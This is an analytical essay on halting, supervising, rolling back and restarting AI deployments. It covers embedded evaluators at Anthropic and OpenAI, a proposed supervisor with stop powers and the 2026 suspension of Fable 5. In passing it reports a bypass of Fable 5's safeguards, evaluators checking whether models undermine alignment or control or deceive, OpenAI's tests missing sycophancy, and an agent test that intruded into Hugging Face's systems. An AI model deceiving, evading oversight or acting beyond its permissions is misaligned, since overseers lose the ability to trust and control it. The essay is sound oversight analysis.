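A dispute in October 2026 centred on how much evidence an authority should need to block a model. Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web, and objected that evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

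A serious argument for involving a court is that an official who can block a model at will might do so for political reasons or to favour a competitor, and a judge could make the government explain its decision. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it suspended Anthropic's models in June, and that the company accepted a power to block unsafe deployments as long as the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

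The word "imminent" makes this standard hard to meet, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, and early evidence of a new danger is usually incomplete. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers couldn't have shown a court that the seals would fail. If the government has to meet this standard before anything stops, the release continues while both sides argue, and the developer gains from every day the decision is delayed.

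A law could instead let an official impose a short hold for a serious, specific reason, and require a court's approval to extend it. The government would need modest evidence for a three-day delay and strong evidence for a three-month one. Companies would still lose some time to mistaken holds, but they would have a quick way to end them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar arrangement, in which an independent supervisor could order a brief emergency stop that only a separate body could extend.

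### Outside evaluators inside the developers

While legislators argued, two AI companies started letting outsiders work inside their offices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic writes that evaluators need expertise and independence, including holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

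METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the first results under this arrangement and shows how much the power to redact can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

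A reader therefore knows what kind of evidence is missing, which is much better than an unmarked gap, but can't check the reasoning. The redactions may well be justified, since details of how to speed up AI research would help less careful companies. But they mean the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic, though METR has less reason to be optimistic.

On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An employee who had argued the same thing in July would have waited 113 days for this independent support. A power to stop would probably have made no difference here, because METR thought the risk was low,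 but in a worse case a delay of that length would be far too long.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine efforts to align or control them, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work.

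Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an even shorter stay, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review is useful because OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy altogether in 2025. Six weeks is long enough to assess a set of tests, but too short to follow a model from training to release.

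Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think it falls far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them without being forced to, but argued that the programme does not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a separate commitment under the White House Accord, which several developers had signed, and Mowshowitz found this plausible.

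The criticism seems fair. A limited scope works well when everyone already knows which question to ask, but evaluators who are allowed to look only at alignment tests are unlikely to find an unexpected problem elsewhere. Broad access carries a risk, since each additional person with access to a model's secrets could leak them, but Anthropic evidently considered that risk acceptable.

Neither arrangement makes the evaluators' approval a condition of release. The tasks that Apollo Research and Transluce describe are investigating and publishing, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to share evidence and conclusions. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Evaluators can still have influence. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release after SecureBio reported a weakness, but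 SecureBio had no veto, and OpenAI could have released the model anyway.

### A supervisor with a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor like those that oversee banks. A bank supervisor can look inside the bank, as METR can look inside Anthropic. It also has three things that the evaluators lack: pay that the bank can't withhold, a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the power to act at the last step.

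For an AI developer, all the participating companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If nobody resolved it, she could block any action on a short published list:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
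- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The person who holds this power wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the company couldn't dismiss her. She would read the full record of each override, so an employee whose warning had been rejected would know that someone who could stop the release would see the warning. This would do little for the hypothetical tester, because bad advice about tablets isn't on the list. The proposal suits dangers that could affect people far beyond a product's users, and companies would still need internal rules for everything else.

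One objection is that the company will gradually capture its supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite Boeing, which checked its own 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two crashes killed 346 people, and Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while signing its accounts. They would require supervisors to serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job at the company. NASA similarly requires people with separate managers and a separate budget to check software that astronauts' lives depend on.

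Separate pay doesn't solve the problem of expertise. Few people understand frontier models well enough to supervise them, and many who do have worked for a developer or will later. State agencies have the same difficulty, and LawAI urges California to give its officials access to specialists. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose bringing in outside technical advice and publishing every limit on access, but concede that the supervisor will always depend partly on the company to explain what she sees.

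This dependence weakens a second check but doesn't make it useless. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of dangerous versions got past one reviewer and 9 per cent got past two independent ones. Suppose the supervisor is the second reviewer, but in half the cases she doesn't understand the evidence and accepts the company's conclusion. About 20 per cent of dangerous versions then go ahead (half of 30 plus half of 9). That is about a third lower than with the company alone, and the share falls further with each case in which she learns enough to disagree.

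Companies will also object that a supervisor would slow them down, but bank supervisors seldom use their strongest powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that bank supervisors use the lower steps a thousand times for every use of the top one. The researchers would also give companies a fast appeal. They accept that a low threshold for stopping would disrupt safe work, while a high one would let danger through. The objection about delay is strongest when a supervisor has to learn a new model from the beginning. It is weaker when she has followed the model through training, which is a good reason to keep her on site all year.

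### Credit Suisse

The opposite danger is that a supervisor never uses its strongest power. FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about the bank for years. In its review of the crisis, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points that the bank had to address. FINMA used many of its powers but not the strongest one, and in March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA later said that its powers needed strengthening.

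FINMA's strongest power was very hard to use, which is one reason it may look timid. Taking away the licence of a bank that size could have caused the panic that a supervisor is supposed to prevent. A threat that would do so much damage isn't very credible, and a bank that doubts it will be carried out has less reason to obey earlier warnings. A supervisor of AI companies whose only real power was to ban a company's main product would face the same problem. Keeping a release at 5 per cent for two days would be much easier, and a company that had experienced a few such holds would take the supervisor's questions more seriously.

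Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require the supervisor to record her decisions not to act, and would have someone review them. If a supervisor had to write down every three months why a bank with hundreds of open problems could carry on as before, she too might start to find the reasons weak. A reviewer could at least see if she kept giving the same one.

### Leaving the contract

All of this would start as a contract between companies, because no law yet provides for it. A developer that faces a stop after years of work could withdraw from the contract, reorganise, or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract will hold only willing companies and will be weakest when it is most needed. They want the contract to specify what happens when a company leaves, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition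 of doing business. The power to stop training runs and releases would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed, so that one careful company would not bind itself alone. They think governments will eventually have to pass laws.

Bank supervision began with an agreement among the banks. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. This worked partly because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. An AI developer that left a voluntary supervisor today would lose some goodwill but could keep its customers and computing power. A cloud provider could change that by stating in its contracts that it will not run a training job the supervisor has stopped.

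## Rolling back and restarting

Whoever orders a halt, an engineer has to carry it out, and "stop the release" could mean several things. If the tester's warning about the invented assistant leads to a halt when 5 per cent of users have the new version, the engineers could freeze the release at 5 per cent, return those users to the previous version, or limit access to the company's own testers. If the assistant can also act, for example by reordering a prescription, they could remove only that permission. They could also withdraw the assistant altogether.

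A rollback helps only if the old version doesn't have the same fault, and withdrawing the assistant leaves people who rely on it without reminders to take their tablets.

### A toolkit for correcting a release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a framework for such choices at a time when they found very little public work on what a developer should do after release. They expected tests to miss some dangers, and users to find new ways of extending a model. They grouped the possible responses into five kinds:

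| Kind of correction | Example | Use for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model, or keep access only for approved customers | Keep the new version for clinical testers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Little use here |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter the model's answers, or reset long sessions | Reset each conversation after 20 messages |
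| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off outside tools | Stop it from reordering prescriptions |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut the power or delete it | Withdraw the assistant |

The tester's transcripts all come from long conversations, so a reset might remove much of the danger within hours and let everyone keep the assistant. Doctors would still have to check, because a user can complain about the same side effects again in the next conversation.

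The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery. Most of the work is in preparation. The developer decides what will trigger a correction and who may order one, writes the right to restrict access into its contracts, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. Without that list, it would have to either cut off emergency services or leave the attackers' access unchanged.

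Later work has filled in other parts. Perez adds the legal questions of what evidence should justify a stop and whose knowledge should count.

*Statement 35* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to introduce a system in phases. They must also understand what automatic model updates would do and how to disable them. Under *Statement 36*, they should have a rollback strategy that protects their data. The system should return automatically to the last stable version after a failure that the agency has defined in advance as critical, and people should decide how to respond to any other failure.

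These two statements therefore require phased rollout but only recommend having a means of rolling back. A warning from staff will usually need a human decision, since nobody can define every failure in advance, but neither statement specifies who should make it. The concern for data is sensible, because an old version may be unable to read records that the new one has written.

### How far a company can undo a release

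Release choices differ greatly in how much a company can take back. This ranking runs from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Release choice | What the company can take back | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Their access, within minutes | What they have learned or copied |
| A 5 per cent share of users | The new version | Advice those users have followed |
| General release | The new version, more slowly | The same for far more people, and customers' products that depend on it |
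| Permission for an agent to act | The permission | Payments, messages and deletions already made |
| Published weights | Nothing on other people's computers | Every copy |

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on them. One company's irreversible release can also force another to halt. In a second invented scenario, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to get past the filters on a competitor's product. The competitor withdraws its product from everyone, even approved customers, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

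A company needs a separate plan for actions an agent has already taken. It can cancel a draft order and refund a mistaken charge, but it can't recall a message that 10,000 people have read. It needs a log of what the agent did, which the agent must have been keeping before anything went wrong. Delays also help, because if payments wait an hour before leaving the account, a halt within that hour still stops them.

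### Stopping in a safe state

The EU AI Act requires a halt in a "safe state" but, as Perez points out, leaves open what counts as one. He contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with a chemical plant, where operators must shut equipment down in sequence. With AI agents, several parties each control part of the system, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face could end the intrusion into its own systems in July 2026 but had no control over the OpenAI test that caused it.

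A safe state also depends on what people do once the system has stopped. Suppose 100 patients a month get worse on the wards of the hospital that bought a warning tool. Nurses doing regular scoring rounds used to spot 70 of them in time. The tool spotted 80, so the nurses gave up the rounds. After a faulty update, the tool spots only 60, and a nurse reports the missed patients. If the hospital switches the tool off that afternoon, nurses without scoring rounds may spot only 40. It would do better to restart the rounds before switching the tool off. If the update had made the tool recommend dangerous doses, the hospital should switch it off at once, because leaving it on would do more harm than a temporary lack of scoring rounds.

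O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting a model down could lead to deaths in some industries, and want developers to help safety-critical customers first by moving them to a weaker model or to human operators. Users also lose a service they have paid for, and any improvement in the new version reaches them later. Some customers will move to a competitor and stay there, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that this will make careful companies fall behind careless ones.

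### Whether easy rollback makes people readier to halt

People should be more willing to order a halt if it is cheap. If a rehearsed rollback cut the cost of holding the assistant from $2 million to $200,000, a halt would break even at a 0.25 per cent chance that the warning is right, down from 2.5 per cent.

There is little evidence that people stop more readily when they have something to fall back on. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products depended on them. They fear that companies will be slower to withdraw models that many products rely on. However, both systems had also embarrassed their makers in public, which is reason enough to act quickly. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready and rolled back within days, although hundreds of millions of people used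 ChatGPT. That fits the argument, as does the example of the water company's repair crews, who stopped a job more easily when another crew could finish it. But in June 2026 Anthropic resisted withdrawing its newest model, even though it had older ones available, because it thought the warning was wrong.

Easy rollback could also make a team more willing to release something it hasn't tested properly. The upper estimate for the assistant is 600 harmful conversations a day. At that rate, 25 more would take place after the decision to stop if rollback took an hour, and 600 if it took a day. But if the company needed five days to notice the problem and decide, 3,000 people would already have received harmful advice. A company could check whether easier rollback made its own staff less careful by comparing how often they held releases, and how much they tested them, before and after the change.

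### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that the government knew of the launch in advance and did not object. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a way its researchers had found to get around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called.

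An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes but no details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, and both models were unavailable by about 10 p.m.

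The government said it acted because military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, carried in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there was a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also say the company failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

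That night, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly, and that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which they thought took the best tools away from defenders.

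Anthropic had answered the warning on its substance, so this was not deferral. The two sides disagreed about whether the answer was good enough. Anthropic's technical case looks stronger, since it later found that every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and a company three days into a launch shouldn't be the only judge of a warning about that launch. Anthropic might have avoided the full withdrawal by sending security questions to an older model for a few days while an outsider checked the report.

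The halt left developers' automated work frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It could also hurt Anthropic's business for longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that investors in the company's planned share sale now know that the government can turn its models off.

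Access came back in stages:

| Date | What changed | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again | The Commerce Secretary judged the safeguards appropriate for them |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models | Anthropic had addressed the risks and agreed to look for new ones |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide | The controls had gone, and a new filter was in place |

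The new filter was the main technical change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the company also has to watch for repeated attempts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

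The restart also depended on outside testing and on promises. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how the company had resolved the original concerns. If the old safeguards were already so strong, the promises probably mattered at least as much as the filter.

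Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would give people a better basis for debating how serious the next bypass is, provided that the developer doesn't do the scoring alone.

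### A sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first covid patient, nurses were reporting more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the committee that governed clinical AI switched the alerts off. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates from 0 to 100 how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within six hours. The hospital used an alert threshold of 6. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis on which the model relied.

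*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed that alerts had also surged at hospitals well beyond Michigan. Between the weeks before and the weeks after each health system's first covid case, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The study did not check whether the alerts were accurate, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. Nobody had therefore shown that the model was wrong, but the committee was sensible to act anyway, because even a correct alert does little good if nurses have no time to respond to it.

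The return of the alerts is harder to trace. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues describe a pause. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who led the committee, describes the hospital's threshold in the present tense, so the alerts had apparently resumed. None of the three accounts gives the date or the evidence behind the decision to resume them, which would have been useful to another hospital with the same model.

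### The Veterans Affairs records system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) halted a system that was not AI but whose restart is better documented. It introduced this new records system from Oracle Cerner at a hospital in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. *VA Halts Future Launches of Its Oracle Cerner Health Record System* (2023) reports that delays in care and risks to patients followed almost immediately, and that the department still extended the system to more sites in 2022. That November, lawmakers raised concerns that two veterans might have died because of the system's complexity.

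The department began listing the system's faults and in April 2023 announced a halt to future deployments while it made improvements at the five existing sites (VA 2023). MeriTalk reports that the department exempted one launch planned for 2024. *Despite ‘full stop’ on flawed health record system, VA will keep using it*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the system stayed on where it was already running, so the department had not rolled it back. Veterans in Spokane remained exposed to any remaining faults, but returning to the old system would also have carried risks, because two and a half years of their medical notes were in the new one.

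According to Edwards (2023), the department said it would resume the rollout once the system met several criteria, including a better experience for veterans and clinicians and higher productivity at the existing sites. It restarted in 2026. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November testimony from Congress's auditors at GAO, reports 13 launches in six months. The first six sites had launched between October 2020 and March 2024. The department plans 26 more launches in 2027.

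Officials told the auditors that four VA hospitals in Michigan were generally meeting their performance targets. But a survey of users was unfinished, and the department had not fully carried out 11 of the auditors' 18 earlier recommendations. At least some of those concern scheduling, so the count doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Still, clinicians' experience was one of the conditions the department set in 2023, so finishing the survey before the next launch would be sensible.

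An association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for another pause and for independent reviews of patient safety (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). A former Oracle employee alleges that she lost her job for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). That is one person's account, but the association's request doesn't depend on it.

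### What a restart decision needs

A restart should begin with an answer to the original warning. For the assistant, the engineers would show the tester what they changed and let her try the same kinds of conversation again. The restart can go ahead even if she thinks the problem remains, but that decision is an override, and whoever makes it needs to put their name to it and give reasons.

Some of the evidence for restarting should come from someone outside the rollout team, because the team has an interest in bringing its product back. Government testers had that role for Fable 5. At the invented company, two doctors from another department could write and judge the new test conversations. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 conversations with no harmful advice to bring the highest plausible rate of such advice down to 1 in 1,000.

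Few companies would run that many before each restart, so the release should resume with fewer users than it had when it stopped. The fixed assistant is a new version, and the weeks that users spent with the faulty one provide little evidence of how the new one will behave. It could return to 1 per cent of users, even though the old one had reached 5. After its August 2026 pause, OpenAI similarly resumed smaller training work before its largest run. The VA's 13 launches in six months were a large first step by comparison.

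Finally, the decision needs a named person to review the results, a date for that review, and a rule that the release stays at its current size until the review is done. For the assistant, the reviewer might look at a fresh sample of medical conversations and any new complaints after two weeks. A hold also needs a review date, or a useful product may stay off for months because nobody is responsible for checking whether the reason still applies.
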